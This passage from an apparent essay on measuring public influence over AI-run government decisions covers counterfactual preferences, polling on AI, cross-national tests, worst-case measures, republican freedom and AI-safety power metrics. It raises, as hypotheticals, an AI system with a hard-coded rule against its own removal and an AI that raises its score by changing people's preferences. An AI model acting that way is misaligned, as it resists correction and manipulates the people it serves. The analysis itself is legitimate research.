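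King and Zeng's tests measure how far a question is from the data without fitting any model. Their reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, argues that data-based checks are much better unless the researcher is certain both of the model's form and that it still applies to the new case. Hardly anyone could be certain of both when modeling a government.

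### Past outcomes and past preferences

Analysts can use history in two ways, which face different objections. One is to estimate influence from past preferences and past outcomes together, as Page and Shapiro and Gilens and Page did. Both the weights and the outcome function then come from the past, so the estimate describes institutions in which legislators, officials and lobbyists did the work, before AI systems took over any of it. The estimate can serve as a baseline, but data that end in 1979 or 2002 can't show what an AI system will do with a request from the public today.

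A longer record makes estimates of current influence worse if the institutions changed partway through. In a hypothetical city, policy moved 0.8 units per unit of public demand for twenty years, then only 0.2 units after an AI system took over planning. Five years later, an analyst who pools all 25 years would get about 0.68 if demand varied equally in both periods, and a figure even closer to 0.8 if demand varied less after the change. The analyst would report a mild decline, although the public's influence had fallen by three quarters.

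The other way is to take only the preferences from the historical record and give them to the current system. The city could feed its AI planner what residents wanted in each of the last 25 years, hold everything else at today's values and compare the plans. This uses the current outcome function. The correlation between citizens' and elites' preferences is no longer an obstacle, because the analyst can change one group's preferences while keeping the other's fixed.

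She also doesn't have to extrapolate, because she can enter a demand far outside the historical range and see what the planner would do with it. She faces King and Zeng's problem only for the parts of the process she can't run, such as the council that amends the plan or the firms that respond to it. So in this exercise, restricting the distribution to historical variation is her choice, and she can easily add the large shifts missing from the record.

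Analysts may need to convert past survey answers before using them, because some questions ask about change relative to conditions at the time. Gallup asks whether immigration should be kept at its *present* level, increased or decreased. People who want the same number of immigrants every year will answer "decrease" when arrivals are above that number and "increase" when they are below it. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response, and it may explain part of the sharp drop in "decrease" answers between 2024 and 2025. Someone who answered "decrease" in 1995 wanted fewer immigrants than in 1995. An analyst who gives that answer to a current system as a request for fewer than now may be testing a preference the respondent never had.

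### Opinion about AI

Decisions about AI itself have very little history to draw on. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports yearly polling by the Pew Research Center on the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. An analyst at the end of 2022 would have had two readings one point apart, and the next reading was 14 points higher.

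The spread now depends on the starting year. The standard deviation is about 1 point for data from 2023 onwards and about 7 points for data from 2021 onwards. If other drivers have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the marriage example, the human share is about 4% using the shorter series and 67% using the longer one.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it has also changed within age groups. It rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, and these changes nearly cancel in the total. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows something similar in the share who think AI does more harm than good. The overall share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so it stayed within its past range. Among under-30s it was 30%, 27%, 36% and 47% from 2023 to 2026, and the last figure is 11 points above any earlier one.

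Attitudes toward AI can change quickly, even within a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. YouGov (2026), however, found no significant change in the share expecting fewer jobs between September 2025 and February 2026, when it was 63%.

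Joining different polls to lengthen a short series introduces differences in question wording. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys and points out that many people choose a middle answer if there is one. Gallup offers "equal amounts of harm and good" and Quinnipiac does not, which probably explains much of the 16-point gap between their 2026 figures. Even Pew's series is not perfectly uniform, since the 2021 question included a definition of AI and used the phrase "computer programs".

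Polls about concern also don't show what people want done, which is the information a measure of influence requires. Polls on data centres come closer. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who call data centres mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January 2026 to 49% in August. In Politico's poll (2026), opposition to building one within three miles of the respondent's home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. A test of a site-planning system in January, using the range of opinion recorded by then, would not have covered public opinion nine months later.

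## Cross-national variation

American polling on AI goes back only a few years, but an analyst can also draw counterfactual preferences from other countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. An analyst who wants to know how an American system would respond if Americans worried less could therefore use the views of a real public that worries less, such as South Korea's.

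The reason for using other countries' preferences is that people in one country could come to want what people in another want. Becker, Borner and colleagues give this some support in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, where they note evidence that differences between societies in attitudes to risk and waiting pass from person to person through culture. If one population learned its attitudes, another might learn them too. This might take generations, so other countries' preferences are a better guide for judging an institution built to last than for forecasting next year's influence.

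### Transplants and regressions

One of two ways an analyst can use other countries is a transplant test, in which she holds one country's decision system fixed and feeds it each country's preferences in turn. For example, she might give a Dutch AI budget planner the preferences of Swedes, Poles and Kenyans and compare the budgets. Only the preferences change, so any difference between the budgets is the planner's response to them.

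In a cross-country regression, she compares what people want in each country with the policy each country has, and fits a line. Her countries now differ in their institutions as well as their preferences. If the true response is $b$ in every country, the slope of the line is

$$\beta = b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H, A)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

$H$ is a country's average preference, and $A$ is the combined effect of the other drivers of its policy. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is positive if the other drivers push policy up in the countries where people want more of it. The regression gives the true response only if the covariance is zero.

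Suppose residents of five countries want public spending to be 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50% of national income. In each country, an AI planner keeps spending at a level the government fixed years ago, whatever residents want. The same history shaped governments and residents, so the fixed levels match what residents want. Regressing spending on residents' preferences across the five countries gives a slope of 1, as if residents had full influence. A transplant test in any of the countries correctly gives 0.

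The regression can also underestimate influence. Suppose every planner follows its residents one for one, but the countries that want more spending have more debt, so lenders' limits cut their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points. All five countries then spend 30%, so the regression slope is 0, while the transplant test gives 1.

The transplant test requires running a system on inputs from other countries, which an analyst can do with an AI planner but not with a parliament. Regressions use the policies that the whole process produced, so they reflect the effects of parliaments, courts and lobbies.

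### How far apart countries are

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Its latest complete wave covers 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines that wave with the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The World Values Survey began its next wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026.

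*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses World Values Survey data to compare how much the distribution of answers changes when one characteristic of the respondents changes. The change was largest for country (0.478), followed by education (0.288), income (0.281), age (0.272) and gender (0.214).

People's preferences vary much more within countries than between them. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. Differences between country averages accounted for only 7 to 13.5% of the variance in individual preferences, depending on the preference, and the rest was within countries. Even so, nationality predicts preferences better than age or income does.

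These shares are probably too low. Random errors in people's answers add to the variance within countries but mostly cancel out in a country's average. Falk and colleagues note that when people answer a single question of this kind twice, the correlation between their answers is typically 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for that would raise the share for patience from 13.5% to roughly a quarter. Falk and colleagues are confident that no share exceeds 50%.

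*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) applies such a correction to data on 1.14 million people, and also removes disagreement between survey programmes that cover the same country. The between-country share rises from 7% to 12% for economic left–right views and from 18% to 42% for commitment to democracy.

Pew's percentages give the share of variance in opinion about AI that is between countries. When a fraction $p$ of people give a certain answer, the total variance is $p(1-p)$. Concern averages about 35% across the 25 countries, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so about 4% of the variance is between countries. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively varies more, from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and about 8.5% of its variance is between countries.

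### Individuals and averages

When only a small share of the variance in preferences is between countries, the measured human share depends heavily on whether the analyst uses the spread of individuals or the spread of country averages. If individuals have a standard deviation of 1 and 15% of the variance is between countries, the country averages have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.15}$, or about 0.39. In the linear system $Y = H + A$, with $\sigma_A = 1$, the human share of the variance is 50% using the spread of individuals and $0.15/1.15$, or 13%, using the spread of country averages.

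The table repeats this calculation for the measured shares.

| Attitude | Source | Share of variance between countries | Standard deviation of country averages | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to democracy | *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* | 42% | 0.65 | 30% |
| Social liberalism | Same | 24% | 0.49 | 19% |
| Economic left–right | Same | 12% | 0.35 | 11% |
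| Patience | Falk and colleagues | 13.5% | 0.37 | 12% |
| Willingness to take revenge or punish | Same | 7% | 0.26 | 7% |
| Trust in own country to regulate AI | Calculated from Poushter and colleagues | 8.5% | 0.29 | 8% |
| Concern about AI | Same | 4% | 0.20 | 4% |

The right spread of counterfactual preferences depends on whose influence is being measured. When an AI system decides one person's benefit claim, the preferences should vary as much as those of individuals. When it sets a national budget, they should vary only as much as those of whole populations, which is far less. On a normally distributed trait, about one person in 44 is more than 2 standard deviations above the world average. A country whose average citizen was 2 of these standard deviations above the world average would be 5 country-level standard deviations above the average country.

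Drawing counterfactual preferences from countries, the narrower distribution, can hide influence in a system that ignores preferences close to the world average. For example, a planner that acts only on preferences at least half a unit from that average acts on 62% of preferences drawn from individuals but only 20% of those drawn from countries.

Groups within a country can supply some of the missing range of preferences. In Greece, Poushter and colleagues found that 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. An analyst could ask what a Greek system would do if all Greeks thought like young Greeks, which may be more likely than Greeks coming to think like South Koreans.

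### Opinion and policy in 31 European countries

Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018), in *The opinion-policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, ran a large cross-country regression on 20 specific policies, such as smoking bans in bars, that cross-national surveys had asked about between 1998 and 2013. They recorded whether each country had the policy fully, partly or not in place at the time of the survey, which gave 491 cases. Policy tended to follow opinion. On an average issue, the odds of having more of the policy were about 1.6 times as high when public support was ten percentage points higher.

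The strength of this link varied greatly between issues but hardly at all between countries. Rasmussen and colleagues estimate that the variance of the opinion coefficient was 44 across issues and 0.01 across countries. The link was negative for a ban on plastic waste in landfills.

Rasmussen and colleagues also counted how often policy matched the majority's view. It did in 63% of cases overall, compared with 100% for military involvement in Afghanistan and 7% for warning labels on alcohol. Without the labels and the landfill ban, the overall figure would be 69%. Choosing which issues to include therefore also determines how they are weighted in the overall figure. Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that their issues are not a random sample, since they could only use those the surveys asked about.

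Like the distance measures that Dür describes for lobbying, a match of this kind measures success rather than influence. The regression comes closer to measuring influence, but Rasmussen and colleagues state that their design allows causation in both directions. Citizens may have adopted their leaders' views, and a transplant test on the same governments could then give a response near zero.

They found no sign that the link between opinion and policy depends on the electoral system, federalism or the relative power of parliament and government. Policy did match opinion less often in countries with two legislative chambers (57%) than in countries with one (69%). But the estimates are imprecise. For federal states, the additional effect of opinion is 2.67 with a standard error of 1.81, while the average effect of opinion is 4.91. The data are therefore compatible both with no difference between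 federal and unitary states and with a difference larger than the average effect.

A regression can also leave out influence that people have. *Public Opinion, Turnout and Social Policy* (Oser and co-authors) studied redistribution in 21 OECD countries from 1980 to 2014 and found that the cabinet mattered more than parliament. Voters help to decide who sits in the cabinet, so an analyst who holds the cabinet's ideology fixed while estimating the effect of public opinion excludes one of the main ways opinion affects policy.

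### Few countries, and related ones

Countries also copy one another, trade, and share languages and religions, so related societies are not independent observations. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. In the data of Falk and colleagues, the ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and differences between seven world regions account for about half of the variance in patience between countries. A regression on 76 countries that ignores this dependence will make its estimates look more certain than they are.

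Dependence matters less for the transplant test, which uses other countries only as a source of inputs. But it still affects the weights, because a region divided into many states contributes many similar preferences. Europe, for example, supplies 25 of the 76 countries but has less than a tenth of the world's population.

Weighting countries by population avoids this but lets a few large countries dominate. India has about 40% of the people in Pew's 25 countries. Switching from equal to population weights raises average trust in one's own country to regulate AI from 55% to 67%, and the standard deviation from 14.5 to about 21 points. The share of variance that lies between countries rises from 8.5% to about 19%. If the other drivers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the change in weights alone raises the human share from 68% to 81%.

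Weighting countries equally treats each as one example of what a society can want, which suits a test of how wide a range of preferences an institution can respond to. Weighting by population makes more sense if the question is what preferences a person drawn at random from the world would find around her. Neither is obviously right for a Dutch planner. The Netherlands might resemble Belgium in twenty years but is much less likely to resemble India, so an analyst could reasonably give more weight to similar countries, though she would have to define similarity.

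People in different countries may also come to want similar things if they use the same few AI assistants. National average preferences would then move closer together, and the human share would fall even if every government's system responded exactly as before.

### The same question in different languages

Falk and colleagues took unusual care to make answers comparable. Gallup tested the questions in 22 countries, translated them into each language and back, and scaled the sums of money to local incomes. Even so, the country rankings differ from those in other surveys. The correlation with the closest World Values Survey question is 0.49 for trust, 0.20 for altruism and 0.09 for patience. The correlation for patience is low partly because the World Values Survey question is about whether children should learn thrift. An analyst who switched from one survey's measure of patience to the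 other's would give the planner almost unrelated preferences for the same countries.

Two surveys can also disagree about the same country. According to *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Icelanders in an election study were 0.78 standard deviations away from Icelanders in the European Social Survey. That is twice the typical distance of 0.39 between a country and the world average in the example above.

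Low figures may reflect missing opinions. In India, 19% of Pew's respondents were mainly concerned about AI, 39% were equally concerned and excited, 16% were mainly excited, and about a quarter gave no answer. Among those who answered, 26% were mainly concerned. High concern does not rule out demand for AI. In a survey of 21 countries for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Requests for "more" public spending, like past survey answers, need converting before they are transplanted from one country to another, because Swedes and Americans start from different levels of spending.

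Some researchers now fill gaps in surveys by asking language models to answer as citizens of a given country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared a Qwen model's answers with the European Social Survey. The model put countries in roughly the right order on trust in the police, with a correlation of 0.82. On attitudes to homosexuality the correlation was −0.82, so the order was nearly reversed. The model also understated the differences between countries, which would lower the human share in a transplant test that used these simulated populations.

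### Preferences that no country holds

A cross-national distribution gives no weight to preferences that no national public holds. In none of Pew's 25 countries were more than three in ten adults mainly excited about AI, so a test based on these figures never includes an enthusiastic public. American concern was at the top of the range in 2025 and rose slightly in 2026. Substituting another country's preferences into an American system would therefore nearly always test a less worried public, even though Americans have lately become more worried.

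The gap matters most for demands that people have had no reason to make. Few populations have had to decide whether to remove a working AI system from their tax office or courts, so there is little survey data on the question. If such a system had a hard-coded rule against its own removal, testing it with the current preferences of people in all 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey might never trigger the rule.

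## Worst cases

Survey data are unlikely to include the one preference that would trigger a rule against a system's removal, but an analyst can search for it with a worst-case analysis. At least three different calculations could be called "adversarial", and they can give very different results for the same system.

Suppose an AI system sets a library's weekly opening hours. Residents want 40 hours and get 40. If they wanted more, the system would provide more, up to 50 hours. The analyst considers counterfactual preferences of 50, 60, 70 and 80 hours.

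She can look for the smallest response:

$$D_{\min} = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} D(h)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of preferences she considers, and $D(h)$ is the ex post influence if residents' preference changes from today's to $h$. Measured as a response ratio, $D(h)$ is 1 if residents want 50 hours, because they ask for ten more and get ten more. It falls to 1/2 at 60 hours, 1/3 at 70 and 1/4 at 80, so the minimum is 1/4. Finding the minimum requires no weights, but the result depends on which preferences she includes. Adding 120 hours would halve it.

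Alternatively, she can look for the largest response, which is the total range that Napel and Widgrén consider:

$$R = \max_{a}\left[\max_{h} Y(h,a) - \min_{h} Y(h,a)\right]$$

$Y(h,a)$ is the outcome when people want $h$ and the other drivers have the value $a$. Under the present budget, residents can move the hours from 40 to 50, a range of 10. If a larger budget would raise the system's limit to 70, the range is 30, because the formula uses the most favourable value of the other drivers. Napel and Widgrén point out that in yes-or-no voting this measure only separates voters who can never matter from everyone else. In the 1958 Council of Ministers, Luxembourg would score 0 and the other five countries 1. They consider a version that holds the other drivers at their actual values more promising, and it gives 10 here. Like the original formula, channel capacity, which some AI safety researchers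 use to measure power, is an optimistic maximum.

Finally, she can look for the worst distribution near a baseline:

$$\min_{Q:\; d(Q,P)\,\le\,\varepsilon} M(Q)$$

$P$ is the baseline preference distribution, $Q$ is an alternative, $d$ measures the distance between them, $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed, and $M$ is the measure of influence. With equal weights on preferences for 50, 60, 70 and 80 hours, the average response ratio is 0.52. If each weight can rise or fall by up to a fifth, the worst distribution puts 20% on each of 50 and 60 hours and 30% on each of 70 and 80, which lowers the average to 0.475.

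### What an unlimited adversary finds

If the analyst removes the limit $\varepsilon$, the result depends on the measure. For an average response, write $q_h$ for the weight on preference $h$. Then

$$\mu(Q) = \sum_h q_h\, D(h) \;\ge\; \sum_h q_h\, D_{\min} = D_{\min}$$

The inequality holds because no response is smaller than $D_{\min}$, and the last step holds because the weights add up to 1. The average equals $D_{\min}$ when all the weight is on the preference with the smallest response. In the library example, the worst distribution puts all the weight on 80 hours, which gives an average of 0.25. A single preference is enough to reach the worst case because the average is linear in the weights. Moving weight from one preference to another changes the average at a constant rate, so an adversary who gains by moving a little gains most by moving all of it.

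The same argument shows that no average can exceed the largest $D(h)$, so every distribution over the four preferences gives the library a score between 0.25 and 1. If a system's smallest and largest responses are close together, the choice of weights hardly matters, and an analyst can show this without choosing any. If they are far apart, the difference between them is the most that the weights could change the score. Anna's range is 0 to 1, and the researchers who scored her 0 and 1 had picked weights that gave the two extremes.

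A variance share, by contrast, is zero whenever all the weight is on one preference, because the average outcome can't vary with a preference that stays the same. That is why the share was zero for the public that wanted the same thing for fifty years. The total index is zero for the same reason. Both results hold for any outcome function, as long as other drivers move the outcome at all, so a system that gives residents everything they ask for and a system that ignores them both score zero. If an adversary can choose any distribution, the worst-case result is therefore always that people have no influence, and it contains no information about the system.

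In the linear system $Y = H + A$, shrinking the standard deviation of preferences from 1 to 0.2 cuts the human share of the variance from 50% to 4%. A worst-case variance share therefore mostly reflects how far the analyst lets the spread shrink, so she has to justify that limit for the result to be meaningful.

### Tilting the distribution a little

Hart and Gremaud's method, which looks for the small change of distribution that alters an index most, builds in such a limit. Hart and Gremaud treat the variance share as a function whose input is a whole probability density, the curve $\phi$ that shows how likely each value of the inputs is. The method has four steps:

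1. Run the model on samples from the baseline density and compute the index as usual.
2. Divide the range of the inputs into regions. For each region, calculate the derivative of the index with respect to the density there, meaning how fast the index would rise or fall if the region got slightly more weight.
3. Add weight to the regions where this raises the index and take it away where it lowers the index, or do the reverse to find the smallest value.
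4. Recompute the index from the same samples, weighting each one by the ratio of the new density to the old.

The tilted density in step 3 is

$$\phi_\delta = \frac{\phi + \delta \sum_i a_i \psi_i}{1 + \delta \sum_i a_i\, \mathrm{vol}(R_i)}$$

The function $\psi_i$ equals 1 inside region $R_i$ and 0 elsewhere. The size of $a_i$ is the lowest baseline density in the region, and its sign matches the sign of the region's derivative. $\delta$ sets the size of the tilt and ranges from −1 to 1. Using the lowest density keeps the new density from going below zero, and the denominator makes the total probability 1 again, where $\mathrm{vol}(R_i)$ is the region's volume. Near the baseline, the change in the index is linear in the tilt, so the tilt that changes the index most changes every region's density as much as allowed, just as the worst weights for an average response do.

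In the earlier linear system, the residents' average wish and the AI system's objective are both uniform from 0 to 1, so the human share is 50%. On the residents' scale, the average squared distance from the middle is 0.146 in the two outer quarters and 0.021 in the two inner quarters, compared with an overall variance of 0.083. Tilting the residents' density toward the outer quarters therefore raises the human share, and tilting it toward the inner quarters lowers it. If the AI system's distribution stays uniform, the share ranges from 44% to 55% with $\delta$ at 0.27 in either direction, and from 20% to 64% at the largest possible tilt.

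Numerical accuracy partly determines how large a tilt to allow. Heavily reweighted samples give noisy estimates, so Hart and Gremaud accept a tilt only if it raises the standard deviation of their estimates by at most 50%. On a standard test function with ten inputs, this capped $\delta$ at 0.27. The cap is meant to keep the estimates accurate, not to show which preferences people might plausibly come to have.

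Hart and Gremaud, in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, adapt the method to inputs that are independent but have uncertain individual distributions. They apply it to a model of a contaminant spreading from a source through a moving fluid. The model has nine uncertain inputs, each uniform within 30% of its nominal value, and the outcome is the average concentration in one small area. Their analysis used 10,000 samples, which required 110,000 runs of the model. The strength of the source had the highest total index. Under the tilt that lowers this index most, the strength of the source was only the fifth most important input, although every input kept its original range. Finding this took no further runs. As in the residents' example, the tilt that favoured the strength of the source moved weight towards the ends of its range. An analyst who ranked people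 above the AI system's objective because of a similar lead should try the same test.

One of the method's two versions tilts the joint density of all inputs, which can make independent inputs dependent and so tends to lower the total indices. That version is more suitable if the analyst suspects that the inputs are dependent, as she usually should when they are people's wishes and an AI system's objective.

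The tilted density gives no weight to preferences that the baseline leaves out and little extra weight to rare ones. At $\delta = 0.27$, the weight of one preference relative to another can change by a factor of at most $1.27/0.73$, or about 1.7. If 0.1% of the baseline weight is on a preference for removing the AI system, the worst tilt puts less than 0.2% on it.

A result may also look robust because the search covered only small changes to the distribution. In a model of atmospheric convection with six inputs, Hart and Gremaud gave one input a distribution with almost no weight at the top of its range. The regions they first chose each covered that input's whole range, so the lowest density in every region was tiny. This kept the tilts tiny, and the indices looked robust. When they divided the range differently, the indices changed more.

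Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2024), in *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, require that a changed distribution be able to include values that nobody has observed. Reweighting the observed values can't do this, so they measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move along the scale. Suppose residents' wishes have always been between 40 and 60, and all of them rise by 1. The Wasserstein distance is 1, which is small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, is infinite, because wishes between 60 and 61 had zero probability before.

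A worst case can also start from a change that a specialist can recognise. In one example, economists know the distribution of wages before a shock, when the median was $2,000, and expect the median to fall by $200. They run their model on the distribution closest to the old one that has a median of $1,800. An analyst of influence could similarly test a planner on the distribution closest to last year's opinion in which the median resident wants a fifth less spending.

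Even with this distance, an adversary can drive the variance share to zero if the limit is large enough. The distance from a distribution to a single point at its mean is its standard deviation. In the linear system with both standard deviations at 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the adversary halve the standard deviation of preferences, which lowers the human share to 20%. A limit of 1 lets it put all the weight on one preference, so the share is zero again. The smallest slope stays at 1 whatever the limit.

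### Influence that survives a change of will

The best-known philosophical reason for giving an unlikely preference so much importance comes from Philip Pettit and the republican tradition, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone is dominated in a choice if another agent can interfere in it more or less at will, even if that agent never does. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets her say what she likes at election time, she speaks with the employer's permission, which Pettit thinks is less than freedom.

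Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, explains how Pettit's earlier work divides this into two requirements. A free person's preferences must be decisive whatever they are, and also whatever other people's attitudes to her are. In terms of the outcome function, influence must survive changes in people's own preferences and in the other drivers:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H},\; a \in \mathcal{A}} D(h,a)$$

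$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of values that the other drivers could take.

Isaiah Berlin argued that if freedom meant only being able to do what one wants, a person could become free by ceasing to want what others forbid. Measures of influence that average over people's actual preferences have the same flaw, which is why a measure should not depend on those preferences. Suppose a benefits system does whatever claimants request, except that it never passes an appeal to a human official. If one request in ten is for an official, the system's average response is 0.9, counting a granted request as 1 and a refused one as 0. Once claimants learn that such requests fail, they might make only one in a hundred, and the average would rise to 0.99 even though the system hasn't changed. The smallest response, which a worst-case measure uses, is 0 in both cases.

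Pettit includes the requirement about others because a person could otherwise become free by flattering whoever has power over her. A city's AI planner might follow residents' preferences one for one because its vendor wants to renew the contract. If the vendor could install a different objective overnight, the planner's smallest response to residents across the vendor's possible aims may be zero, even though the current slope is 1. On Pettit's definition, the vendor dominates residents only if it knows that it has this power.

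### Wishes that no system could grant

Critics reply that this standard is impossible to meet. Moen lists Keith Dowding, Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and several others who have made this objection to Pettit. If a person is free to do something only when she could do it whatever everyone else wanted, nobody is ever free to do anything, because there is always some possible combination of preferences in which others stop her. Protection doesn't solve the problem, since protecting one person means restraining others.

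The smallest response is also zero for every planner, however obedient, if the set includes every conceivable wish, because some wishes are unachievable. For example, residents might want lower taxes, higher spending and no new debt, and no planner could deliver all three. The variance share under an unlimited adversary was zero for every system for a different reason, which was that preferences did not vary.

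The minimum can even be negative. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) examines Pettit's model of popular control, in which the government may choose only policies that satisfy every norm that all citizens accept. Ingham's example has two citizens and three policies, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the government prefers $z$ to $x$ and $x$ to $y$. Both citizens accept a norm of equal opportunity, which permits $x$ and $y$, and a norm of efficiency, which permits all three. Citizen 2 also accepts a norm of meritocracy, which permits only $y$. The government therefore picks $x$, which citizen 2 finds unacceptable.

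She then drops equal opportunity and meritocracy and adopts a principle of John Rawls that permits only $x$, the policy already in force. But efficiency is now the only norm that the two citizens share, so the government is free to switch to $z$. Her move towards $x$ has pushed policy away from it. Ingham proves that, in general, popular control in Pettit's sense implies either that the government sometimes responds perversely, as here, or that a single citizen's views determine policy.

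Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that protecting individuals conflicts with controlling the state. People need the power to resist their government to be free from its domination, but a people with this power can also dominate any individual. According to Moen, Lovett and Pettit reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that good institutions can prevent any group from coordinating to take over the law. Moen adds that the norms behind those institutions may change, so people still depend on one another's will. The conflict also affects the choice of measure. A public that could redirect every decision of an AI system would, as a group, score as high as possible on smallest response, but each member would be exposed to whatever the rest decided.

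The usual response is to limit the set of preferences. Pettit asks for adequate rather than absolute security, and only in the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for a good life in a given society and that everyone can exercise at once. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A trivial penalty doesn't give them such a reason, and social norms may protect them well enough where the law doesn't. Moen thinks such a moderate standard may be achievable, but finds it too vague to say for certain. Pettit has conceded that we can identify the relevant range of possibilities only intuitively and case by case.

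For a public and an AI system, the requirement that everyone can exercise a liberty at once suggests a more definite rule, that a wish should be included only if some available system could grant it. The library can't open for 200 hours a week, because a week has 168. It could open for 80 if the city paid for more staff, so the response of 0.25 at 80 hours reflects a decision about the library and should count. Under this rule, a minimum of zero means the system refuses something possible. Somebody still has to judge what is possible, just as somebody has to judge which preferences are reasonable.

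Adding preferences to the set can only lower the minimum influence or leave it unchanged, so two systems are comparable only if they are tested on the same set. For example, a city that added new preferences to its test every year could report declining influence even if its planner stayed the same.

### The smallest change that makes a difference

Another measure reverses the question and asks how little people's preferences would have to change to alter the outcome:

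$$\tau(h) = \inf\{\,|h' - h| \;:\; Y(h',a) \neq Y(h,a)\,\}$$

Here $h$ is the current preference, $h'$ is any other, and $\inf$ is the smallest value or, if there is none, the limit the values approach. Napel and Widgrén mention the idea in a footnote, where they credit it to Matthew Braham and suggest $1/\tau$ as a measure of ex post influence. Like the smallest response, this measure needs no probabilities.

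It distinguishes people whom the local slope treats alike. In the example with an agenda setter at 0.7 and voters at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the policy is 0.4, twice the second-lowest voter's ideal point:

| Person | Local slope | Smallest effective change |
|---|---|---|
| Voter at 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Voter at 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Setter at 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Voter at 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Voter at 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
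| Voter at 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the setter's ideal fell below 0.4, she would propose it and get it. The voter at 0.1 would affect the outcome once her ideal rose above 0.2, because she would then become the voter who limits the setter.

The measure does not account for how far the outcome moves. Any change in residents' wishes alters the rigid water price by a thousandth as much, so $\tau$ is 0 and their measured influence is unlimited. An analyst can fix this by defining $\tau$ as the smallest change that moves the outcome by a stated amount. Residents' wishes would then have to change by 1,000 units to move the water price by 1. No change would get the library open for more than 50 hours, so $\tau$ is infinite and $1/\tau$ is zero. The same is true of a system with an unbreakable rule against its own removal, however many people want it gone.

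For a group, the analyst can count how many people would have to change their minds to change the outcome. If 60 of 99 voters support a proposal, 11 of them would have to switch to defeat it. This count is easy to explain to a city council and doesn't require a scale for the strength of anyone's wishes.

However, a small change in preferences isn't necessarily likely. Suppose a policy on same-sex marriage would be reversed if support fell from 69% to below 50%. That 19-point drop is five times the typical yearly change in Gallup's marriage series, though opinion on immigration has moved more than 19 points in a single year.

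## How formal measures of human power in AI safety choose the goals

AI safety researchers who measure human power usually can't say which changes of opinion are likely, because they are thinking about what people might want over decades. Several of them also want an AI system to use the measure as its objective, so that it acts to increase human power. If the measure depends on how people's preferences are distributed, the system might raise its score by changing those preferences, a problem that a political scientist studying past votes doesn't have.

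### Averages over reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, examined the claim that capable AI agents will seek power whatever their goals are. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they represent a goal by a reward function, which gives every state of the world a number. Their measure, POWER, is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

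Here $s$ is the current state and $R$ is a reward function drawn from the distribution $D$. $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward an agent starting in $s$ could collect, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

The formula also applies to people. Suppose an AI planner prepares an empty plot in a town. If it lays foundations, residents can later choose a clinic or a school there. If it spreads topsoil, they can only have a park. Let $D$ give each of the three uses an independent reward, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Topsoil then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and foundations have a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

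Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the choice of $D$. If $D$ contains only the goal of having a park, topsoil has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and foundations have 0. With topsoil, residents have no choice, but they score 1 because the only thing they can have is what they want, so POWER includes luck in Barry's sense.

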